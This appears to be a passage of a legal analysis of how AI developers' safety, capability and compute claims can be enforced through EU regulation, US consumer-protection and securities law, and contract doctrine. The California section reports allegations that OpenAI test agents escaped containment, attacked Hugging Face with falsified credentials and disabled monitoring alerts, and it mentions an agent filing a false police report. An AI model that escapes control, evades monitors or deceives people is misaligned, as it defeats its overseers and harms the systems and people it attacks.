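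If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission would find it harder to hold developers to much of what they declare about their internal tests. Their reading is incomplete, though, because a provider has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will pass the threshold, usually well before release.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The answers could have more legal significance than the companies' earlier voluntary briefings, because a company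 can clearly be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request.

Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step. By early December the Commission had apparently not opened proceedings to fine any provider of a general-purpose model, and it had announced no binding commitments under Article 93. Nobody has therefore tested in court whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking such a commitment.

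The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. The article sets no deadline and allows the Commission to protect trade secrets. Without the list, an outsider generally can't tell whether a provider has notified a particular model or persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Even a complete list would not have to include the compute figures.

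## Can a false safety claim be punished as deception of the public?

In the United States, a developer can break consumer-protection law by making a false safety claim in an advertisement, a blog post or a voluntary policy, even if no AI statute covers the document. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, does not have to prove that anyone acted on the claim. California's attorney general does not have to prove this either when suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. But these laws mostly deal with what companies tell their customers, and how far they cover a developer's statements about its own internal testing is uncertain. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may test this.

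### The federal test for deception

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC set out three conditions for calling a practice deceptive:

- The company says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
- The claim would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do about a product or service.

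A claim can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to deceive. It only has to mislead a significant minority of consumers, because an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The policy statement gives the example of a drug advertisement addressed to doctors.

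Under this test, a company can deceive people with a true number. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but didn't name the harness. To call that deceptive, the FTC would have to argue that the announcement implied a comparison with scores from the Standard harness, and that the comparison mattered to the businesses that buy access to the model. OpenAI could answer that its customers use OpenAI's own tools, so the higher score is a better guide to what they will get. Nobody appears to have brought such a case.

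The FTC does not need to prove that anyone relied on a claim, because it acts to stop a practice, not to compensate a particular buyer. It can therefore judge the claim by its likely effect and step in before anyone has lost money. Reliance does matter if the FTC seeks refunds, but courts presume it. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), a case about heat detectors sold as fire-safety devices, a federal appeals court required the FTC to show that the company had made material misrepresentations and spread them widely, and that people had bought the product. The company could then try to prove that buyers had not relied on the misrepresentations.

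The FTC also presumes that some claims are material, including express claims, claims about health or safety, and claims about a product's central characteristics, such as performance or cost. It presumes an omission is material if the company knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information to evaluate the product. A company can rebut these presumptions with evidence that consumers did not care.

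The FTC's main weakness is its remedies. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order against the practice, and only a company that breaks the order risks civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. A developer that makes one false safety claim may therefore have to correct the claim and submit to supervision without paying anything.

### Why a number needs evidence behind it

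Under the FTC's policy on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company writes "tests show 98 percent accuracy", it must have tests that show this. If it doesn't mention its evidence, the FTC decides how much evidence the company needed by considering, among other things, the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field would consider enough.

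A number without evidence is deceptive even if it later turns out to be right, because readers will assume somebody measured it. Suppose a developer tests a safeguard against 20 attacks, the safeguard blocks 19, and the developer advertises that it "blocks 95 percent of attacks". The calculation is correct, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as low as 75 percent. An expert might well say the developer lacked a reasonable basis for the claim.

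Authorities have applied these principles to AI companies in several cases about declared figures.

| Company and product | What the company claimed | What the authority alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98 percent accuracy | 53 percent on general-purpose text |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition software (FTC, 2024) | Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
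| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records (Texas, 2024) | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | Likely inaccurate; Texas published no alternative figure |

Workado told customers that it had developed its detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. On ordinary text, it was 53 percent accurate, little better than guessing. Good results on academic papers would not have supported Workado's claim to the general public. In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that imposes no fine but requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence, and notify customers.

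The IntelliVision case is the closest of the three to a declaration of training compute, because the figure described what went into the model and not how well it worked. The FTC treated the number of faces in the training data as something that could mislead buyers, presumably because more varied data suggests a more reliable product. A developer that overstated its training compute to make a model look more capable could face a similar argument. Consumer law would be poorly suited to a developer that understated its compute to stay below a legal threshold, since buyers probably wouldn't choose a model because it used less compute.

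Texas's case against Pieces concerned a system that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is false information that a model makes up. To support that figure at 95 percent confidence, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Attorney General Ken Paxton said his investigation had found the figures likely inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. The company paid no penalty in the settlement, but agreed that if it advertises such a figure, it will either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor assess the product.

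### Has the FTC narrowed its approach?

The FTC has withdrawn from one kind of AI case, but apparently not from cases like Workado's. In 2024 it alleged that Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, had given its users the means to deceive other people. The final order barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC set that order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review earlier orders for such burdens.

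The FTC accused Rytr of selling a tool that others could misuse, not of lying about how accurate or safe the tool was. Andrew Ferguson opposed the Rytr case as a commissioner, but he was chairman when the agency finalised the Workado order. A developer that misdescribes its own safeguards is in a position more like Workado's, so the Rytr decision gives it little protection. The developer might still hope that the FTC, which is under instructions not to burden AI companies, will pursue other cases.

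On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes the largest AI developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). By early December, the agency had apparently not accused any of these developers of deceiving the public.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each adjective is a separate ground for suing. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. It can be unfair if, for example, the harm it does to the public outweighs its usefulness.

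"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning under the Unfair Competition Law than in an ordinary fraud case. A plaintiff suing for fraud has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was, and that the plaintiff relied on it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. The law also has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception.

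Private plaintiffs have to prove more. In 2004, California voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have lost money or property "as a result of" the practice. In the *Tobacco II* cases (2009), in which smokers challenged decades of cigarette advertising, the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff who complains of a false statement must have relied on it. The statement need not have been the only reason for the purchase, and a court can infer reliance if the statement was material. In a class action, only the named plaintiffs have to show reliance.

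Suppose OpenAI had falsely said that its test environments were secure. A business that bought a subscription partly because of that statement might be able to sue. Hugging Face suffered the attack, but it would have difficulty suing on the fraudulent ground because it lost nothing by believing OpenAI. The attorney general can sue without finding a customer who relied on the statement or a company that was attacked.

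Four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to the Hugging Face attack and to later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent allegedly submitted to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs ask for an injunction, but they still have to show that they lost money or property. They may benefit from a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue because it had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy.

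A private plaintiff might also try to use the "unlawful" ground to enforce SB 53. Only the attorney general can collect that law's penalties, but California courts have often let plaintiffs base an unfair competition claim on a statute that gives them no right to sue. A developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. No court appears to have decided the point.

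### What California alleges against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI Group PBC and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco on 16 November.

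The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it developed its models. The table compares OpenAI's assurances, as the state describes them, with the related allegations.

| Alleged assurance | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
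| It monitored its models robustly | OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring |
| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately removed protections during training and experiments, and did not comply with its own internal policies |

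Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the allegation about disabled monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that they are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

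The date of each assurance matters for the fraudulent ground. The July attack is good evidence against an earlier statement that the test environments were secure. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim on 7 August that it had implemented "universal monitoring", because the company said it had strengthened its controls by then. The October report may be better evidence against that claim, if the agents switched off monitoring after 7 August.

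Whether a claim can be punished also depends on its wording. OpenAI could argue that "robust" is an opinion and that no reasonable reader takes it to mean a model can never escape. "Constant oversight" is easier to disprove, because the state could look for test sessions that nobody monitored. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

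The state may need OpenAI's internal records to show what was happening when the company gave each assurance. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

### The claims and the missing statute

California brings two claims against OpenAI, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the complaint. In the unfair competition claim, the state calls OpenAI's statements about safety fraudulent, and its development of highly capable models without matching safeguards unfair. It also argues that the agents themselves deceived people by using stolen or falsified credentials to enter other organisations'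 systems.

SB 53 does not appear among the laws cited on the complaint's title page or in Vinyas's list of alleged violations. The state has not publicly explained why, but using the older Unfair Competition Law avoids two arguments that OpenAI could make under SB 53. SB 53's ban on false statements mostly concerns catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could say that its assurances about everyday testing had nothing to do with harm on that scale. It could also rely on SB 53's good-faith exception.

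OpenAI's policies still serve as evidence in the case, because the state alleges that the company ignored them while telling the public it took appropriate precautions.

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks the return of money obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

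How a court counts violations would decide whether these penalties matter to OpenAI. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the total to $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The violations in that case included the individual marketing materials the company had distributed.

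OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI for a problem that all the major developers had found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address it since the attack, and would continue to work with the attorney general. This answers the charge of unsafe testing more than the charge of deception. If every developer has trouble containing its models, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others, but it could still have misled people by saying it had the problem under control.

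In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any of the allegations as of early December.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts. Four are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

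The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns statements closer to ordinary advertising than those in California's case. It alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and that its advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to manage a 2,000-acre farm did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A court could easily identify the consumers to whom OpenAI addressed these claims.

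It may be harder to prove that the claims were false. Florida cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news in about 45 percent of their answers. But that study covered several companies' products, and an advertisement about farming is not a claim about news accuracy. The state's argument that OpenAI omitted a necessary warning seems stronger, because it does not depend on an exact error rate.

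On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 other states, including Florida and Texas, told OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack might have broken consumer-protection laws. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they demanded that the company preserve its records about the attack and about any concerns over the safety of its tests. According to Vinyas, most of the other states that have sued OpenAI treat ChatGPT's users as the people it deceived, while California focuses more on the public and the owners of the systems that the agents attacked.

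### Is a safety framework a claim to consumers?

A developer accused of deception over its safety framework could object that consumers never saw it. Frameworks are long technical documents, and their readers are mostly regulators, researchers and journalists. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with emails probably doesn't know that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework exists. If nobody chooses a product because of the document, a false statement in it seems immaterial under the FTC's test.

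The FTC could answer that it presumes express claims to be material. But it bases that presumption on the idea that a company wouldn't pay to advertise something unless it thought buyers cared. That reasoning fits Workado's accuracy figure much better than a framework that California law requires a developer to publish, since the developer would have to publish it even if no customer were interested. The presumption for safety claims is also easier to apply when a product might hurt its buyer than when it might hurt a stranger.

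The FTC has long brought deception cases over privacy policies, even though hardly anyone reads them. A company that promises in its policy not to sell customers' data and then sells it can't escape liability by showing that few customers read the policy. A safety framework is similar in that few people read it and it describes how a company handles a risk that customers can't observe for themselves.

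A claim can also reach consumers through other people. A hospital's security team might read a system card and approve the model for a thousand staff, or a journalist might report that a developer never releases a model without a certain safeguard. The Johnson & Johnson case involved misleading information for doctors as well as patients, and the company lost despite arguing that surgeons already knew the risks. Pieces also made its claims to hospitals, not to the patients whose records it summarised.

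Deception law still applies to claims made to specialists, but the standard is different. AI researchers know that a model which passes a test may still be dangerous, so "we found no evidence of this capability" is less likely to mislead them than to mislead a parent. But they are no better placed than other readers to discover that a developer never ran the test, because only the developer knows whether it did.

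OpenAI could also argue that freedom of speech protects its safety publications because they contribute to a public debate about AI. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The court treated these as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without deciding the question.

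A false statement about the safeguards on a released model is the easiest to punish, especially if the developer repeats it in a launch announcement or to business customers. A false statement about internal testing is harder to punish because it doesn't describe what the customer is buying. California might argue that some customers would refuse to support a company that tests dangerous models carelessly, just as some of Nike's customers cared about factories they would never see. If the court rejects that argument, the state can still win on public nuisance or on the ground that the testing was unfair. Neither requires proof that a customer was misled, though OpenAI would then be liable for how it tested its models rather than for what it said about the tests.

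## When can investors hold a developer to its figures?

Shareholders have reason to care how a developer runs its internal tests, because an accident can bring lawsuits and reduce the value of their company. In the United States, they have two main ways to sue over what the developer declared. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements in almost any setting, but investors have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers even honest mistakes, but only those in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus.

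Both are duties of accuracy, and investors who win usually get money.

### Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1942, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a fact if the omission makes a statement misleading. The rule applies to private companies as well as public ones, and it can cover blog posts and system cards as well as filings if investors could be expected to use them.

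Suppose a listed developer announces, "The model does not reach our high-risk level." Its safety team has already seen the model do everything in the definition of that level. The shares trade at $100, and they fall to $80 when the truth comes out. A shareholder who bought at $100 has to prove four main things:

- The statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. A one percent chance of an accident that would halve the company's value could therefore be material.
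- The company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Carelessness is not enough.
- The shareholder relied on the statement.
- The false statement caused a loss. If the whole market fell by 5 percent that day, the developer will argue that $5 of the $20 had nothing to do with its model.

When the safety team has the test results and someone else writes the announcement, investors may find it hard to prove that the developer knew a figure was false. American courts disagree about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

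The SEC can also enforce Rule 10b-5 and, like the consumer-protection authorities, does not have to prove reliance or loss.

### How a share price can stand in for reliance

Few shareholders read system cards, but in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that shareholders relied on a false public statement even if they never read it. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied that it was discussing a merger, and shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. The court reasoned that in an efficient market, a share's price reflects public information about the company, including false information, so anyone who trades at that price relies indirectly on the false statement.

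To use this presumption, investors must show that the false statement was public, that the market was efficient, and that they traded after the statement was made and before the truth came out. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014) that the company can defeat the presumption by proving that the statement did not affect the price.

The presumption doesn't help holders of private shares, because no efficient public market sets the price. They have to prove that they knew of the statement and invested because of it. A fund that asked a developer about its safety tests and received a false written answer could prove this. Someone who bought shares from a former employee without seeing any company documents probably couldn't.

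OpenAI's investors are still in this position. The company has filed confidentially for a public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to go public in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

### Section 11 and honest mistakes

Section 11 makes a company liable if its registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, even if the company acted in good faith. Buyers generally don't have to prove they relied on the falsehood, unless they bought after the company had published earnings for at least the twelve months following the date the statement took effect.

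Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus that it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was twice that because of a spreadsheet error. Under Section 11, the developer would be liable for the honest mistake if the difference was material, for instance because investors had used the figure to estimate what the next model would cost. If the error appeared only in a system card, Section 11 would not apply, and an honest mistake would not make the developer liable under Rule 10b-5.

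Directors can also be liable, as can underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), unless they show that they investigated reasonably. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 22 underwriters, so each of them had a reason to ask for evidence before the sale. SEC staff may also ask a company to substantiate its claims, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains, but the SEC does not vouch for the answers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

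Section 11 limits how much buyers can recover. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq the next day. Somebody who bought at the opening price and later sold at $60 would lose $51.50 but could recover at most $23, because damages are calculated from no more than the offer price. The company could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the false statement caused the fall.

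Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a company whose registered and unregistered shares had both traded from the first day. Anthropic's buyers could have a similar problem. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. A share bought on the Nasdaq might therefore have come from an employee. People who received shares directly in the offering can trace them more easily. They include many members of the public, since Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for retail investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

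Six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement. Section 11 covers only registered shares, so it probably gives these companies no claim, even if they read the same prospectus as everyone else.

### Four defences

A developer might state an opinion, such as "We believe the model does not reach our high-risk level." Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case, a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks.

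The developer could still be liable if its executives did not hold the stated belief, or if the sentence included a false statement of fact, such as "because it passed all our tests". It could also be liable for omitting facts about the basis for its opinion that readers would not expect. Investors would assume that somebody had tested the model, but not that every researcher agreed, so the developer could probably leave out one junior employee's doubts. It would be much riskier to leave out that the head of safety had reached the opposite conclusion.

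An honest but wrong compute figure in a prospectus is therefore more likely to make the developer liable to investors than an honest but wrong risk assessment. Adding "we believe" doesn't by itself turn the figure into an opinion, though the developer could reasonably describe the figure as an estimate.

Vague praise such as "we take safety seriously" is usually immaterial to investors, because it wouldn't lead anyone to pay more for a share. *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) gives companies a related argument against the presumption of reliance. Shareholders had sued the bank over statements such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" after learning of its conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that the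 shareholders could not continue as a class.

Vague statements are difficult for shareholders to use against a developer because specific bad news can lower a share price that those statements never supported. If news breaks that a developer skipped its biological weapons test, its shares may fall, but that does not show that "we take safety seriously" had kept them up. The news would match "We test every model for biological weapons risk before release" much more closely.

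In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil and did not tell investors that a coming international limit on sulphur threatened demand for it.

A developer that never mentions its test environments could therefore keep quiet about a model's escape from one. If it writes "we test our models in isolated environments" when it knows a model has escaped, it has told a half-truth. Silence is riskier in a registration statement, because Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require. Under those rules, companies must disclose their main risks and known trends likely to affect the business, which helps explain why Anthropic's list of risks is so long.

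**Forward-looking statements.** In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for predictions by listed companies. It protects a prediction in a private suit if the company labels it as a prediction and includes meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

Suppose a listed developer announces, "We expect this run to use 2 × 10^26 operations," and warns that a chip shortage could cut the run short. If the run stops at 8 × 10^25, the safe harbour should protect the developer. But the safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. For those statements, the developer would have to rely on the opinion defence or on an older court-made rule, under which specific warnings can stop a prediction from being misleading.

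### The SEC's cases about false AI claims

The SEC has punished companies that claimed to use AI when they didn't, or when people were doing much of the work.

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Sanction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
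| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts" | The claims were false or misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company (2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop, with no penalty |
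| Nate, a private shopping company (2025) | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Workers allegedly completed them by hand | The SEC sued the founder, and prosecutors charged him with fraud |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings, under rules for investment advisers that don't require proof of intent. The SEC considered Presto's cooperation and finances in deciding not to impose a penalty. Nate's founder had raised more than $42 million, and prosecutors alleged that the app's true rate of automation was effectively zero. His case shows that a false capability claim can lead to fraud charges even when the developer is not listed or close to an offering.

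Presto and Nate made claims that investigators could test by counting how many orders or purchases needed a person. A dispute with a frontier developer would more likely be about how well a real system works, and the developer could challenge the test or call its statement an opinion. As of early December 2026, the SEC had apparently not brought a case against a frontier developer over its compute, capability or safety claims.

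### What the prospectuses contain

Two frontier developers have public prospectuses. Anthropic filed its first version on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May and sold its shares in June. OpenAI's filing remains confidential.

The compute figures reported from these documents are mostly in dollars or units of power. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. As with FLOP, the total depends on what the company counts. National Law Review notes that the contractual obligations table comes to about $320 billion, and that another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments is not included in either total. Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers, so an investor can't work out from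 these amounts how much compute went into any one model.

Whether a figure was accurate also depends on when it was filed. In May, SpaceX reported that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. By October, Anthropic was reporting that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The companies had made further agreements in between, so both figures could have been right when they were filed.

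The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's legal structure as consistent with "our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Investors can check the structure by confirming whether Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The commitment resembles Goldman's statement about integrity, and a court would probably find it too vague to support a claim.

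Rijo reports that in November Anthropic added a sentence on capability, saying its internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This combines a prediction with a statement of present fact about what the estimates indicated. The statutory safe harbour does not cover the prediction because it appears in an offering document.

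The word "may" could also mislead investors if Anthropic had already met the definition when the registration statement took effect. Facebook faced a similar claim for warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California let that claim proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic had met its definition by November. In September, it reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI in its internal measures.

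SpaceX's prospectus makes a clearer prediction about compute. The company plans to put 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity into orbit each year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. SpaceX warns that it needs approvals for radio spectrum and for limiting space debris, among other things, and that "there can be no assurance" of getting them on time or at all. The safe harbour does not protect this forward-looking statement, but the specific warnings should help SpaceX's defence if regulators refuse the approvals. They would help less if SpaceX had privately concluded that the computers would not work in space. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* notes that the technology does not yet exist.

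Dario Amodei's promise to pace training and deployment is not in the prospectus. He published it on the day trading began, after Anthropic had priced the shares, so Section 11 does not apply to it. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor would have to prove that Amodei did not mean the promise or knew that Anthropic would not keep it. Anthropic might invoke the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. The investor could answer that the safe harbour does not cover the promise, because a message celebrating the listing was connected with the public offering. Amodei's wording, "to state it unequivocally", also lacks the caution that would help the promise qualify.

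### Risks that shareholders don't bear

Investor law protects people from paying too much for a share, so it covers a danger to the public only if that danger could affect the share's value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second prospectus to cover those risks.

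Limited liability explains part of the gap. Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. If an accident caused $5 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose their $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining $3.5 trillion. A shareholder deciding what to pay for shares has no financial reason to distinguish that accident from one that caused $2 trillion of damage. In the extreme case, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

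Investors can still use these laws when a company's safety failure lowers its share price. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, including its published accident rate. The case settled for $265 million, which compensated investors only for losses on their shares.

The interests of shareholders and the public can also conflict. Suppose a developer promises to finish safety tests before releasing a model, never intending to wait, and releases it early. The public bears more risk, but the early release brings in revenue and the share price rises. Shareholders who believed the promise were deceived, but they profited from the deception and so have no loss to sue over.

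## Can a promise bind a developer when no AI statute applies?

Under American contract law, someone who acts on a developer's promise and suffers a loss as a result may be able to enforce the promise, even if no AI statute applies. Most of the people a safety pledge is meant to protect can't use this rule, because they do nothing in response to the pledge. A promise to a state attorney general is easier to enforce, and lying to the federal government about a model can be a crime.

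### Contract and promissory estoppel

A contract requires an exchange. If a hospital pays for a model and the developer promises in the contract to keep a specific safeguard running, the hospital can sue if the developer switches it off. A public pledge usually involves no exchange, because the developer asks for nothing in return.

Some public promises do form contracts. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), an English court made a company pay the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Mrs Carlill had accepted the offer by using the smoke ball. If a developer offers $25,000 to anyone who gets past safeguard X, a hacker who succeeds within the rules can probably claim the money. But a developer that says "We will not release without safeguard X" isn't asking anyone to do anything in return, so nobody can accept the promise the way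 Mrs Carlill did.

Courts can sometimes enforce such a promise through *promissory estoppel*. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets out the conditions:

- Someone made a promise and should reasonably have expected it to make another person act, or refrain from acting.
- The other person did so because of the promise.
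- The court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

California courts require a clear and unambiguous promise, and "we take safety seriously" would not qualify. The pledge about safeguard X is more definite than most because it names a safeguard and an event. But developers often reserve the right to revise their policies, and a reader who knows this will struggle to argue that the developer promised to keep the safeguard forever.

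A court may also treat confident language as a statement of hopes. General Motors obtained tax reductions from Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, after saying that its investment would allow a local plant to maintain employment if demand was favourable. When it later decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep the work in Ypsilanti, but an appeals court reversed the order in 1993. The appeals court held that General Motors had made no promise, and that companies routinely talk this way when they want tax reductions. "We will not release" is firmer than anything General Motors said, but a developer could still call it a description of its current plans.

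Reliance is a bigger obstacle. Investors in a listed company can use its share price to show reliance, but people suing under section 90 have to show what they did because of the promise. The table lists some hypothetical plaintiffs.

| Plaintiff | What they did because of the pledge | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
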